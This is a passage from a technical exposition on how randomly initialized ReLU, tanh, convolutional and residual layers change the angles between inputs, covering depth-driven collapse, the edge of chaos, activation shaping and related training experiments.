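Tanh is odd ($\tanh(-t)=-\tanh(t)$), so its series has only odd powers of $\rho$. The series has no constant term, so perpendicular inputs stay perpendicular on average. Because $\rho^3\le\rho$ for $\rho$ between 0 and 1, tanh slightly lowers positive cosines, whereas the ReLU raises them. The table compares several activation functions when the weighted sums have variance 1. Cho and Saul's formulas cover the step function, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, and the square of the ReLU.

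| Activation | $\rho=-1$ | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=0.5$ | $\rho=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| ReLU | 0 | 0.318 | 0.609 | 0.910 |
| tanh | −1 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Step function | 0 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.856 |
| Squared ReLU | 0 | 0.167 | 0.471 | 0.873 |

The row for tanh is so close to the identity because about 93% of its total weight is on the linear term. The row depends on scale, since tanh is not proportional to its input. When the weighted sums are much smaller than 1, tanh is nearly linear and nearly preserves every angle. This is the case for a layer with unit inputs and weight variance $1/N$ when $N$ is large.

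The slope of the dual activation at $\rho=1$ is the factor by which the layer multiplies the small gap $1-\rho$ between nearly parallel inputs. It equals $\sum_k k\,p_k$, the average degree of the terms. For the ReLU the slope is exactly 1, which again shows that the layer preserves small distances. For tanh it is above 1, so small angles grow slightly. For the step function it is infinite, and if two inputs are 1° apart, the layer increases their squared distance, relative to their squared length, by a factor of about 36.

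### What the layer keeps

A more similar pair of inputs also has a larger expected output cosine after a ReLU layer, because the slope of the dual activation, $1-\theta/\pi$, is positive for every angle below 180°. But gaps between similarities shrink, and they almost disappear at angles close to 180°. If two candidates have cosines of 0.60 and 0.58 with a query, a wide ReLU layer narrows the gap from 0.020 to 0.014. The random error of each cosine is about the same as in a linear layer, so near ties between candidates dissimilar to the query are harder to tell apart.

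The layer can also keep all the information about an input. An output determines its input $x$ if at least $d$ neurons are active. Each positive output comes from an active neuron and gives one linear equation for the $d$ coordinates of $x$. Any $d$ Gaussian weight vectors are almost surely linearly independent, so the equations have only one solution. With fewer than $d$ active neurons, $x$ can move slightly in a direction perpendicular to all their weight vectors without changing the output. A fixed input activates about half of the neurons, so a width somewhat above $2d$ is enough. For example, in a layer with 768 inputs and 3072 neurons, about 1536 neurons are active, with a standard deviation of about 28, and only 768 are needed.

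A layer is injective if it gives all possible inputs distinct outputs. This requires more neurons, because some inputs activate far fewer than half of them. For any $d-1$ neurons, there is a nonzero vector perpendicular to all their weight vectors. Each of the other $N-d+1$ neurons is active for either this vector or its negative, so one of the two activates at most half of them. Tilting that vector slightly can switch off the $d-1$ chosen neurons without switching on any others. If $N<3d-1$, this leaves fewer than $d$ active neurons, so a Gaussian layer that narrow is almost surely not injective.

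A counting argument gives a width that is enough. The $N$ hyperplanes perpendicular to the weight vectors divide the input space into

$$2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{i}$$

regions, and within each region the same neurons are active. Reversing any neuron's weights doesn't change their distribution, so in any given region each neuron is active with probability $1/2$, independently of the others. The expected number of regions with fewer than $d$ active neurons is therefore the number of regions times the probability of fewer than $d$ heads in $N$ coin tosses. For large $d$, this product goes to zero when $N$ exceeds about $9.1d$.

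The width at which Gaussian ReLU layers become injective thus lies between about 3 and 9.1 neurons per input. For digit images with 784 pixels, about 7,100 neurons are enough. The transformer layer has four neurons per input, so these bounds don't determine whether it is injective. However, any given input chosen before the weights are drawn can almost certainly be recovered from the layer's output.

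Much narrower layers can approximately preserve structured data. Giryes and colleagues prove that if the inputs come from a known set $K$ on the unit sphere, some procedure recovers each of them from the layer's output with an error of order $w(K)/\sqrt N$. The result covers the ReLU and similar activation functions and comes from one-bit compressed sensing, a theory of recovering vectors from the signs of random measurements. The pattern of active neurons alone contains most of the geometry. For all pairs in $K$ at once, the fraction of neurons that separate two inputs differs from $\theta/\pi$ by at most the order of $(w(K)^2/N)^{1/6}$. Halving this bound takes 64 times as many neurons.

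## Many nonlinear layers

A stack of ReLU layers draws all inputs towards a common direction. Two perpendicular inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.318 after the first wide layer, 0.494 after the second and 0.605 after the third. After 100 layers it is 0.996, an angle of about 5°. Adding neurons does not prevent this, because it only brings the cosine after each layer closer to the value given by the dual activation.

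### The infinite-width rate

In the infinite-width limit, each ReLU layer replaces $\cos\theta$ with $\cos\theta+\psi(\theta)$, as found for a single layer. For small angles, $\psi(\theta)\approx\theta^3/(3\pi)$ and $\cos\theta\approx1-\theta^2/2$. The new angle $\theta'$ therefore satisfies

$$\theta'^2\approx\theta^2-\frac{2\theta^3}{3\pi},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta'\approx\theta-\frac{\theta^2}{3\pi}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac1{\theta'}\approx\frac1\theta+\frac1{3\pi}.$$

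Each layer adds about $1/(3\pi)$ to $1/\theta$, so after $L$ layers $1/\theta$ is about $1/\theta_0+L/(3\pi)$. For large $L$ the angle is about $3\pi/L$, or $540°/L$. The table compares this with the exact iteration for inputs that start 90° apart.

| Layers | Cosine | Angle | $540°/L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.736 | 42.6° | 108° |
| 10 | 0.872 | 29.4° | 54° |
| 20 | 0.948 | 18.5° | 27° |
| 50 | 0.988 | 8.9° | 10.8° |
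| 100 | 0.996 | 4.8° | 5.4° |

The starting angle between two inputs matters less as depth increases. After 100 layers, inputs that started 10° apart are 3.5° apart, and inputs that started opposite each other are 4.9° apart. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (Martens, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) plots the whole map at this depth and shows that it sends every cosine between −1 and 1 into the interval from 0.996 to 1. The similarities stay in the same order, but the gaps between them become tiny.

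### Finite width

Random errors speed up the collapse. In *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Cameron Jakub and Mihai Nica derive the expected change for small angles and wide layers:

$$\mathbb E\big[\ln\sin^2\theta'\big]\approx\ln\sin^2\theta-\frac{2\theta}{3\pi}-\frac2N .$$

The term $2\theta/(3\pi)$ is again the infinite-width shrinkage, and the term $2/N$ comes from the random errors. Both $2/N$ and the variance around this average, about $8/N$, are twice their values for a linear layer.

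The two terms are equal when $\theta=3\pi/N$. Since the infinite-width angle is about $3\pi/L$, the network reaches that point when its depth is close to its width. If we ignore the differences between draws and treat the layer number as continuous, $u=1/\theta$ grows at the rate $1/(3\pi)+u/N$. For inputs that start far apart, the solution is approximately

$$\theta_L\approx\frac{3\pi}{N\,(e^{L/N}-1)} .$$

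When $L$ is much smaller than $N$, the typical angle is $3\pi/L$. At $L=N$ it is 58% of that value, and it shrinks exponentially as $L$ grows further. With 1,000 layers of 100 neurons, the typical angle is roughly 0.0002°, whereas the infinite-width rule gives 0.5°.

*The Neural Covariance SDE* (Li, Nica and Roy, 2022) offers an intuition for why randomness pushes the cosine in one direction. The random errors shrink as the cosine approaches 1, so inputs that happen to move close together tend to stay close. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026) says that infinite-width theory for fully connected networks breaks down at depths proportional to the width. For recurrent networks, which apply the same matrix at every step, it cites work in which deviations from the theory build up over only about $\sqrt N$ steps.

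Jakub and Nica checked their formulas on 5,000 random networks of width 256, with two inputs 0.1 radians (5.7°) apart. After 30 layers, the infinite-width rule gives 4.3° for every network. The finite-width formula gives a typical angle of just under 4° and a spread of roughly a factor of 1.6 either way. A statistical test could not distinguish the predicted distribution from the simulated one after one layer or after 30.

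### Does collapse harm training?

Jakub and Nica also trained 45 ReLU architectures ten times each on three sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs). Each run made one pass through the training data. For each architecture, they used only the layer widths to predict the final angle between two perpendicular inputs. Architectures with smaller predicted angles tended to have lower test accuracy.

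The infinite-width rule predicts the same angle for all the 30-layer networks, but their accuracy on MNIST rose with width, from 31% with 15 neurons per layer to 79% with 30 and 88% with 100. Narrow layers alone do not explain the 31% accuracy, because a five-layer network whose first three layers had 15 neurons each reached 91%. With 50 layers of 50 neurons, accuracy fell to 24%.

This is still weak evidence about angles, because depth, width and the number of weights all vary across the 45 architectures, and every network used the same default learning rate. Training for one epoch mainly measures how fast a network starts to learn, and even the best network classified only 37% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. By Hanin and Nica's theorem, the logarithm of an output's squared length has a variance of about $5\sum1/N_\ell$ in a ReLU network, compared with $2\sum1/N_\ell$ in a linear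 one. The architectures with the smallest angles therefore also have the most variable output lengths, and either property could slow training.

There is a good reason to suspect the angles all the same. Nachum and colleagues point out that after a collapse, as in a very deep linear stack, the later layers can move their weights only along one line. We can estimate how much this slows learning. Suppose a neuron should respond more strongly to $x$ than to $y$, so the derivatives of the loss with respect to its two weighted sums are $-e$ and $e$. If the previous layer's outputs $a(x)$ and $a(y)$ have length 1, a gradient step of size $\eta$ increases the difference between the responses by

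$$\eta\,e\,\|a(x)-a(y)\|^2=2\eta\,e\,(1-\rho).$$

This is $2\eta e$ for perpendicular outputs and about 280 times smaller after 100 wide ReLU layers. Increasing the step size is a poor fix because it also magnifies every change in the response that is common to both inputs.

The layers before the collapse have a different problem, and Martens and colleagues distinguish two cases. If the derivative of the collapsing part is small, little of the error signal reaches the early layers. If the derivative is not small, it must vary wildly from one input to the next, because the function as a whole hardly changes. Similar training examples then give very different gradients, so what the network learns from one helps little with another.

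### Curves that keep their length

Wide ReLU networks belong to the second case. Nachum and colleagues suggest that collapse makes the singular values of the network's input-output derivative nearly zero. Many are tiny, but the few large ones keep the average squared length of a fixed direction unchanged, as in a linear stack.

Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, turn this into a statement about curves. They feed every point of a curve into a randomly initialized network and measure the length of the resulting curve of outputs. With the usual weight variance of 2 divided by the fan-in, and equal numbers of inputs and outputs, the expected length is

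$$\text{(original length)}\times C\exp\!\Big(-\frac58\sum_\ell\frac1{N_\ell}\Big),$$

where the sum runs over the hidden layers and $C$ is slightly below 1. For five outputs, $C$ is about 0.95.

The exponent follows from Hanin and Nica's log-normal law. The network stretches a short piece of the curve by a factor $s$, and $\ln s^2$ is approximately normal with mean $-\beta/2$ and variance $\beta=5\sum1/N_\ell$. So $\ln s$ has mean $-\beta/4$ and variance $\beta/4$, and the mean of $s$ is $e^{-\beta/4+\beta/8}=e^{-\beta/8}$. On average, fifty layers shorten a curve by about 3% if each has 1000 neurons, and by almost half if each has 50. The shrinkage is therefore "slight" only when the network is much wider than it is deep.

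A ReLU layer shrinks large angles by a greater fraction than small ones, so a curve can keep its length while its ends come together. For example, a quarter circle between two perpendicular inputs can be cut into 900 pieces of 0.1° each. After 50 infinitely wide layers, each piece still spans about 0.099°, so the pieces add up to 89°, but the two ends of the curve are only 8.9° apart. The image of the quarter circle must therefore change direction many times, bringing distant points close together.

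Hanin and colleagues compared their formula with averages over 500 random initializations of each architecture, using a straight segment as the input, and found a close match. Their result contradicts earlier papers, which held that the length grows exponentially with depth. One of those papers had dropped a factor of 2 from the denominator of a lower bound that is raised to the power of the depth. With that factor missing, the bound grows exponentially at the standard initialization. The length does grow exponentially if the weights are larger than in the standard initialization.

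### Order and chaos

With tanh, the size of the weights decides whether inputs converge or separate. Ben Poole and colleagues described the two regimes in 2016, and Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues used them in 2017 to choose initial weights for very deep networks. Let every layer have $N$ neurons, weights of variance $v_w/N$ and biases of variance $v_b$. In the infinite-width limit, the mean square of the weighted sums settles after some layers at a value $q$ that satisfies

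$$q=v_w\,\mathbb E\big[\tanh^2(\sqrt q\,g)\big]+v_b ,$$

where $g$ is a standard normal variable. From then on, each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs by

$$\chi=v_w\,\mathbb E\big[\tanh'(\sqrt q\,g)^2\big].$$

If $\chi<1$, the network is in its ordered phase, and nearby inputs converge exponentially fast. If $\chi>1$, it is in its chaotic phase, and nearby inputs separate until they reach a fixed distance. The boundary $\chi=1$ is called the edge of chaos. For tanh, it starts at $v_w=1$, $v_b=0$ and runs towards larger values of both, passing through $v_w=1.95$, $v_b=0.09$.

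Martens and colleagues give a chaotic example with erf, an S-shaped function similar to tanh whose dual activation has a simple formula. A single layer hardly changes any cosine. But if we iterate the formula without biases, squared distances between nearby inputs grow by about 1.7% per layer, so they double about every 41 layers. After 500 layers, inputs that started 60° apart have a cosine of about 0.01, and even inputs that started 8° apart have a cosine of only about 0.1.

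This also loses the geometry, though less harmfully. The inputs remain distinct in the later layers, which may learn to fit the training set. However, almost every pair of inputs is now nearly perpendicular, so the network has little basis for treating a new image like similar training images. Gradients also tend to grow as they propagate back to the early layers.

On the boundary itself, inputs still converge, but slowly. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, gives the rule for a small gap $\epsilon=1-\rho$ in a smooth activation function:

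$$\epsilon'\approx\epsilon-\kappa\epsilon^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \epsilon_L\approx\frac{\epsilon_0}{1+\kappa L\epsilon_0}.$$

The gap falls like $1/L$, compared with $1/L^2$ in a ReLU network. The constant $\kappa$ is small when the weighted sums are small, because tanh is then almost linear. At the setting Caesar recommends for 96 layers, $\kappa$ is about 0.02, and those layers raise a cosine of 0.9 to only 0.917, while 96 ReLU layers would raise it to 0.997.

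Finite width moves the boundary. At $\chi=1$ the squared distance between nearby inputs stays constant in the infinite-width limit, but in a finite network it shrinks in most draws, as squared lengths do in a linear stack. In a tanh network of width 64 with $v_b=0.05$, Caesar finds that the typical squared distance shrinks by a factor of about 14 over 100 layers. Raising $v_w$ by about $8/N$ stops this shrinkage. Simulations had shown this shift before, but calculations had not. According to Caesar, they disagreed because the calculations tracked the average over many networks, which is dominated by a few networks with growing distances, while the simulations tracked individual networks.

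### Shaping the activation function

Another remedy is to make the activation function itself more nearly linear as the network gets deeper. Martens and colleagues do this by scaling and shifting the input and output of each activation function. Their method, Deep Kernel Shaping, rests on a property of the map $C(\rho)$ that a whole infinitely wide network applies to the cosine. If the lengths stay the same from layer to layer, $C$ is a power series with nonnegative coefficients $p_k$ that sum to 1, just like the dual activation of one layer. Suppose perpendicular inputs stay perpendicular, so $p_0=0$. Then

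$$|C(\rho)-\rho|\le\sum_{k\ge2}p_k\,|\rho^k-\rho|\le2\sum_{k\ge2}p_k\le2\sum_{k\ge2}(k-1)p_k=2\,\big(C'(1)-1\big).$$

Controlling the slope at a single point therefore controls the change in every angle. The network's slope is the product of its layers' slopes. In a 100-layer network, a total slope of 1.1, or about 1.001 per layer, is enough to keep every cosine within 0.2 of its original value.

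If a network is too close to linear, its weights must move a long way before it can compute anything strongly nonlinear. Deep Kernel Shaping therefore also sets a minimum amount of nonlinearity. Using this method, Martens and colleagues trained very deep image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without the normalization layers that such networks usually need. When they also removed the skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, they needed a more elaborate optimizer than gradient descent to match the usual training speed. The resulting networks were slightly less accurate on new images than standard networks.

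Li and colleagues worked out how much shaping a network of finite width needs. They use an activation with slope $s_+$ for positive inputs and $s_-$ for negative ones, which can be written as $at+b|t|$ with $a=(s_++s_-)/2$ and $b=(s_+-s_-)/2$. The linear part leaves cosines alone, and the part with $|t|$ raises them. In a wide layer the total change is

$$\rho_{\text{out}}-\rho\approx\frac{b^2}{a^2+b^2}\cdot\frac2\pi\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}-\rho\arccos\rho\Big).$$

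An ordinary ReLU has $a=b=1/2$, which gives the usual dual activation. If the slopes are instead $1+c_+/\sqrt N$ and $1+c_-/\sqrt N$, then $b^2$ is of order $1/N$, so the cosine changes substantially only over order $N$ layers. Li and colleagues prove that this is the only useful scaling when depth and width grow in proportion. If the slopes differ by more than order $1/\sqrt N$, all inputs collapse to the same direction, and if they differ by less, the network behaves like a linear one.

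For 100 layers of 100 neurons, slopes of 1 and 0.9 fit this scaling. The infinite-width rule then predicts that the cosine of perpendicular inputs rises from 0 to about 0.15, compared with 0.996 for ordinary ReLUs. But shaping doesn't reduce the random errors of a linear stack, which are large when the network is as deep as it is wide. In a single random network, the final cosine is often above 0.7 or below −0.7. Li and colleagues model this with a stochastic differential equation that adds the random error of a linear layer to the systematic effect of the activation. In simulations with 150 layers of 150 neurons, the equation matched the whole distribution of cosines, while the infinite-width prediction missed both the spread and the skew.

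Caesar's training experiments compare such remedies at fixed depth and width. Each network had 64 neurons per layer and trained on MNIST for two epochs, without normalization or skip connections. Caesar tuned the learning rate for each method and depth, then trained 100 networks. The table gives the mean test accuracy.

| Network | 32 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, He's rule | 91.0% | 49.1% |
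| tanh, weight variance $1/N$, no bias | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| tanh, edge of chaos adjusted for depth and width | 95.2% | 90.3% |
| ReLU with a negative slope chosen for the depth | 94.0% | 92.5% |

The last figure leaves out 21 networks whose training diverged. At a third of the learning rate, all 100 networks trained, and their average accuracy was 91.1%. Most of the gain for tanh came from the choice of point on the boundary and from a better scale for the first layer. Without the correction for finite width, accuracy at 96 layers was 89.3%, which differs from 90.3% by less than the statistical error.

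These results are stronger evidence that collapse harms training than those from the 45 architectures, because the networks being compared have the same size. They still do not separate the effect of angles from the effect of lengths. Giving a ReLU a nonzero slope for negative inputs also makes lengths vary less. As this slope approaches the slope for positive inputs, the variance of the logarithm of the squared length falls from $5L/N$ towards $2L/N$, its value for linear layers.

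## Convolutional layers and natural images

A random convolutional layer with ReLUs leaves the angles between typical photographs almost unchanged, whereas a fully connected ReLU layer would shrink them. Photographs contain large areas of nearly uniform brightness, where a convolutional layer does little more than copy the image.

### One filter at every position

A convolutional layer has $N$ filters, which are small blocks of weights, for example $3\times3$ pixels. The layer slides each filter over an image of $m\times m$ pixels and computes the inner product of the filter with the patch of image beneath it at every position. For a colour image, each filter has separate weights for each colour channel. The output is $N$ new images, one per filter.

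At each position, the $N$ filters act on the patch as a fully connected layer of $N$ neurons, so the lemma applies there. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) uses this to argue that a random convolution keeps the shapes in an image. But a filter's outputs at different positions all come from the same weights, whereas the lemma's proof requires independent neurons. On a uniform grey image, a filter's $m^2$ outputs are all equal, so they give no more information about the image's length than a single neuron would. *Blurs Behave Like Ensembles* (2021) shows that neighbouring outputs are correlated even when the input is pure noise, because their patches overlap.

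### Linear convolutions

Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the patches of images $x$ and $y$ at position $i$. If the filter is $r$ pixels wide and wraps around the edges of the image, each pixel lies in exactly $r^2$ patches, so

$$\sum_i\langle p_i,q_i\rangle=r^2\langle x,y\rangle .$$

If the weights are independent Gaussians with variance $1/(r^2N)$, the expected inner product of the two outputs is therefore $\langle x,y\rangle$. This is the fan-out rule again, since each pixel feeds $r^2N$ outputs.

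Nachum and colleagues prove that the actual inner product is close to this expectation when there are enough filters. If an image's brightness is spread evenly, the required number is of order $\log(m^2/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. This number depends on the image size because they bound the error at each position separately, then combine the positions with a union bound. At $\delta=0.01$, going from $32\times32$ to $224\times224$ pixels requires only about a third more filters.

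For linear layers, the Gaussian proof for a single length gives a bound without this logarithm. The squared length of one filter's output is a quadratic function of Gaussian weights, so after a rotation it is proportional to $\sum_k\lambda_kg_k^2$, where the $g_k$ are independent standard normal variables and the $\lambda_k$ are nonnegative and sum to 1. Then for every $t<1/2$, including negative $t$,

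$$\mathbb E\big[e^{t\sum_k\lambda_kg_k^2}\big]=\prod_k(1-2t\lambda_k)^{-1/2}\le(1-2t)^{-1/2},$$

because $-\ln(1-2t\lambda)$ is a convex function of $\lambda$ that equals zero at $\lambda=0$. The right-hand side is the factor for a single fully connected neuron. So $N$ filters satisfy the same tail bound as $N$ neurons, whatever the size of the image.

A convolutional layer with $N$ random Gaussian filters preserves the length of an image at least as accurately as $N$ fully connected neurons, but the possible improvement is limited. The squared length of its output has a relative variance of $\frac2N\sum_k\lambda_k^2$, where the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of the second-moment matrix of the image's patches, scaled to sum to 1. The sum of their squares lies between 1 (for a uniform image) and one over the number of weights in a filter (for patches that vary equally in all directions, as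 in noise). For example, 64 filters of $3\times3$ pixels and three colours turn a photograph of $224\times224$ pixels into 3.2 million outputs, which preserve its length as accurately as between 64 and $64\cdot27=1{,}728$ fully connected neurons would.

Reusing weights requires more outputs when there is only one filter. Some fast random projections flip the signs of the input's coordinates at random, apply a single random filter as long as the input, and keep some of the outputs. *A variant of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma for circulant matrices* (2010) proves that on the order of $\log^2(n)/\varepsilon^2$ outputs are enough to preserve the distances between $n$ points, compared with $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$ for independent rows. *On Using Toeplitz and Circulant Matrices for Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (2017) proves that some sets of points need the larger number.

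### Adding the ReLU

With ReLUs, the dual activation $\hat\sigma$ of the fully connected layer applies to each pair of patches separately. Let $\rho_i$ be the cosine similarity of $p_i$ and $q_i$. The formula of Nachum and colleagues for the value on which the output cosine concentrates is

$$\rho_{\text{out}}\approx\sum_iw_i\,\hat\sigma(\rho_i),\qquad w_i=\frac{\|p_i\|\,\|q_i\|}{r^2\,\|x\|\,\|y\|},$$

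while the input cosine is $\rho=\sum_iw_i\rho_i$. Because $\hat\sigma$ is curved, two pairs of images with the same $\rho$ can have different output cosines. The output cosine always satisfies

$$\max(\rho,0)\;\le\;\rho_{\text{out}}\;\le\;\frac{1+\rho}2 .$$

The lower bound holds because $\hat\sigma(\rho_i)$ is at least as large as both $\rho_i$ and zero. The upper bound holds because $\hat\sigma$ is convex, so its graph lies below the line from $\hat\sigma(-1)=0$ to $\hat\sigma(1)=1$, and because the weights $w_i$ sum to at most 1.

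Two-pixel images and one-pixel filters are enough to reach both bounds. Each patch is then a single number, so two nonzero patches have a cosine of 1 if their signs agree and −1 if they differ. Both pairs of images below have an input cosine of 0.6.

- For $(3,4)$ and $(5,0)$, the first pixel contributes $3\cdot5=15$ and the second contributes nothing. The output cosine is $15/25=0.6$, the lower bound.
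- For $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, the first pixel contributes $2\cdot2=4$. The second would contribute $-1$ in a linear layer, but the ReLU makes it 0. The output cosine is $4/5=0.8$, the upper bound.

A wide fully connected ReLU layer would give 0.678 for both pairs.

A convolutional layer can shrink angles less than a fully connected one only if one image is bright where the other is darker, as in the pair $(3,4)$ and $(5,0)$. If both images are bright in the same places, so that their patch lengths are proportional, the weights $w_i$ in the formula sum to 1. By convexity, the output cosine is then at least $\hat\sigma(\rho)$, the fully connected value, so the angle shrinks at least as much.

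### The experiment

Nachum and colleagues passed pairs of images through one random layer of 100 filters with ReLUs and compared the cosine between the two images before and after. They drew 200 random pairs each from Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The filters were 11 pixels wide for ImageNet and 3 pixels wide for the other two datasets.

For all three datasets, the output cosines were close to the input cosines, and the fitted lines had a slope of about 0.97. Identical images keep a cosine of 1, so a line of slope 0.97 through the point (1, 1) would raise a cosine of 0.5 to 0.515. A fully connected ReLU layer raises it to 0.609.

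For pairs of noise images, by contrast, the output cosines followed the fully connected curve. Each image consisted of independent Gaussian pixels, with a chosen correlation between matching pixels in the two images. In slides on the paper, Nachum and colleagues also show the same result for noise with filters 11 pixels wide, so the difference from ImageNet isn't due to filter size.

The noise result has a short proof. For any fixed filter, the two images' weighted sums at a given position are Gaussian because the pixels are Gaussian, and the sums have the same correlation as the pixels. Averaging the product of the two ReLU outputs therefore gives the same integral as for a fully connected layer, except that the randomness comes from the pixels instead of the weights.

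### Uniform patches and shared boundaries

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, unlike those in noise. Suppose every patch of a greyscale image is uniform. A filter's weighted sum at each position is then the brightness there times the sum of the filter's weights. If the weights have a positive sum, the output is a scaled copy of the image, and if they have a negative sum, the ReLU makes the whole output zero. Each filter has the same effect on every image, so the cosines between images don't change.

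Real images also have edges, where patches are not uniform. Nachum and colleagues bound the effect of edges for white shapes on a black background. They define the shared boundary of two shapes as the set of positions where the filter's window touches both shapes but does not lie entirely inside both. The expected inner product changes by at most the number of these positions, and the cosine changes by at most that number divided by the product of the two images' lengths.

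Take two white squares of $100\times100$ pixels, with the second shifted 20 pixels to the right and 25 down. They overlap in a rectangle of $80\times75=6{,}000$ pixels, so their cosine is $6{,}000/10{,}000=0.6$. For an overlap of $e\times f$ pixels and a filter of odd width $r$, the shared boundary has

$$(e+r-1)(f+r-1)-(e-r+1)(f-r+1)=2(r-1)(e+f)$$

positions. With $r=3$ this is 620, so the output cosine is at most 0.662. Summing the exact formula over all positions gives only 0.602, because many boundary patches are still similar in the two images. With filters 11 pixels wide, the bound allows a change of 0.31, but the actual output cosine is about 0.61.

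Doubling the resolution of both images doubles the shared boundary and quadruples the areas, so it halves the bound. Any fixed set of shapes therefore keeps its angles almost exactly at high enough resolution. By the same reasoning, the angles between low-resolution images with fine texture should change more than those between high-resolution photographs of walls.

### Colour

The argument for greyscale images can fail for colour. A uniformly pure red image and a uniformly pure green one have cosine 0, and so does every pair of corresponding patches. The layer raises the cosine to $\hat\sigma(0)=1/\pi\approx0.318$, as a fully connected layer would.

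This hardly matters for photographs, because their colour channels are similar. Nachum and colleagues found that, averaged over 10,000 ImageNet images, the angle between two colour channels of the same image was only about 12.5° and the channels' lengths differed by about 9.2%. If we treat the lengths as equal, a typical pixel's colour is about 7° from grey. Two such colours are at most about 14° apart, and at that angle the ReLU raises the cosine by less than 0.002. Images dominated by a single strong colour are rare enough in ImageNet to have little effect on the fitted line.

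### Subtracting the mean

Input and output cosines matched closely in the experiment, but they may match less closely in ordinary training, because people usually subtract the mean from the pixel values first. Nachum and colleagues note that this subtraction makes the contraction stronger.

A simple pair of images shows how much stronger it can be. One is white on the left half and black on the right, and the other is white on the top half and black on the bottom. With pixel values of 0 and 1, their cosine is 0.5, and at high resolution the layer barely changes it. Subtracting the mean changes the values to $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ and lowers the input cosine to 0. But where one image is positive and the other negative, the patches now point in opposite directions, and the ReLU replaces their negative contribution with zero. The output cosine is therefore about 0.5, the same as without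 subtracting the mean. This is the upper bound for perpendicular inputs and well above the fully connected value of 0.318.

### Deeper convolutional networks

Nachum and colleagues tested only single layers, but they expect the contraction to build up with depth. On uniform areas, the next layer again makes scaled copies, so the contraction starts at the edges and spreads. After $L$ layers of filters 3 pixels wide, each output depends on a window $2L+1$ pixels wide. After 16 layers, this window is wider than a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image, so few windows of uniform brightness remain.

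*A Gaussian Process perspective on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) goes further, predicting that similarities flatten faster with depth in convolutional networks than in fully connected ones because each convolutional layer averages over the positions in a patch. The convexity argument supports this prediction when both images have the same pattern of brightness, but not for images like the two squares.

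*Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared the outputs for different photographs of everyday scenes just before the final layer of a ResNet, a common type of deep convolutional network. The average cosine similarity between the outputs for two photographs was 0.99 with random weights and 0.56 in a trained ResNet-18. The similarity was also high for noise images.

The figure of 0.99 overstates how much the convolutional layers contract the data, because a ResNet averages each channel over all positions before its final layer. Even after a single random ReLU layer, this averaging makes independent noise images look almost identical. Each channel's average depends almost entirely on the size of its filter's weights, so the cosine rises from 0.318 before averaging to nearly 1. A final ReLU would rule out negative cosines, and Liang and colleagues point out that none of their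 networks ends in one, but the standard ResNet applies a ReLU just before the averaging.

Some evidence links similarity at initialization to training speed. In *Beyond BatchNorm*, Lubana, Dick and Tanaka (2021) compared normalization methods in convolutional networks of 10 and 20 layers and in a 56-layer ResNet. Within each architecture, the networks whose outputs for different CIFAR-100 images were least similar before training tended to learn fastest. The correlation was strong enough to predict the fastest method without training. Lubana et al. left out one method that trained unstably. Normalization also changes the gradients, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of similarity.

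High similarity also affects an untrained network's predictions. If the features in the last hidden layer point in nearly the same direction for all images, a random output layer ranks the classes in nearly the same order for every image. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, show that an untrained network can assign every input to one class, depending on preprocessing, the activation function, max-pooling and depth.

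### Changing how the filters start

One way to avoid the spatial averaging is to set all weights in a filter to zero except those at its centre. Martens and colleagues use this "Delta initialization" because it makes the convolution apply the same fully connected layer at every position, so results for fully connected networks apply directly. In 2018, Lechao Xiao and colleagues combined it with orthogonal weights to train tanh convolutional networks of 10,000 layers.

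Nachum and colleagues report that drawing each filter's Gaussian weights on the condition that they sum to zero also prevents the collapse. But this causes the opposite problem, since the weighted sums for different inputs become perpendicular in deep layers. Batch normalization has the same effect. Nachum and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

For zero-sum weights in a wide fully connected network, we can calculate the reason. Such weights cancel the component that all ReLU outputs share, which removes the constant term $1/\pi$ from the dual activation. The cosine between the weighted sums therefore changes from $\rho$ to

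$$\frac{\hat\sigma(\rho)-1/\pi}{1-1/\pi}.$$

This lowers a cosine of 0.9 to 0.87 and one of 0.6 to 0.53, and leaves a cosine of 0 unchanged. Repeating it over many layers brings every cosine below 1 towards zero. *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets* (2021) also centres each filter's weights, and finds that this stops the average squared channel mean from growing in a 600-layer network.

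Zero-sum filters in the first layer have a more drastic effect on images. They output zero on every uniform patch, so only edges produce a nonzero output. Only the outlines of the two overlapping squares remain, and these cross at two points. A single layer therefore makes the two images almost perpendicular, although the cosine between them was 0.6 at the input.

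## Residual connections, normalization and attention

Current networks are rarely plain stacks of layers. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, add residual connections, normalization and attention. At initialization, residual connections slow the collapse of ReLU stacks, layer normalization usually leaves angles almost unchanged, and batch normalization pushes inputs apart. Attention at initialization roughly averages the vectors it receives, regardless of how similar they are.

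### Residual connections

A residual connection adds a block's input $x$ to the output $f(x)$ of its branch, so the block computes $x+f(x)$. In a transformer's feedforward blocks, the branch has two matrices, $f(x)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$. Because $W_2$ has mean zero and is independent of everything before it, the cross terms vanish on average:

$$\mathbb E\,\langle x+f(x),\,y+f(y)\rangle=\langle x,y\rangle+\mathbb E\,\langle f(x),f(y)\rangle .$$

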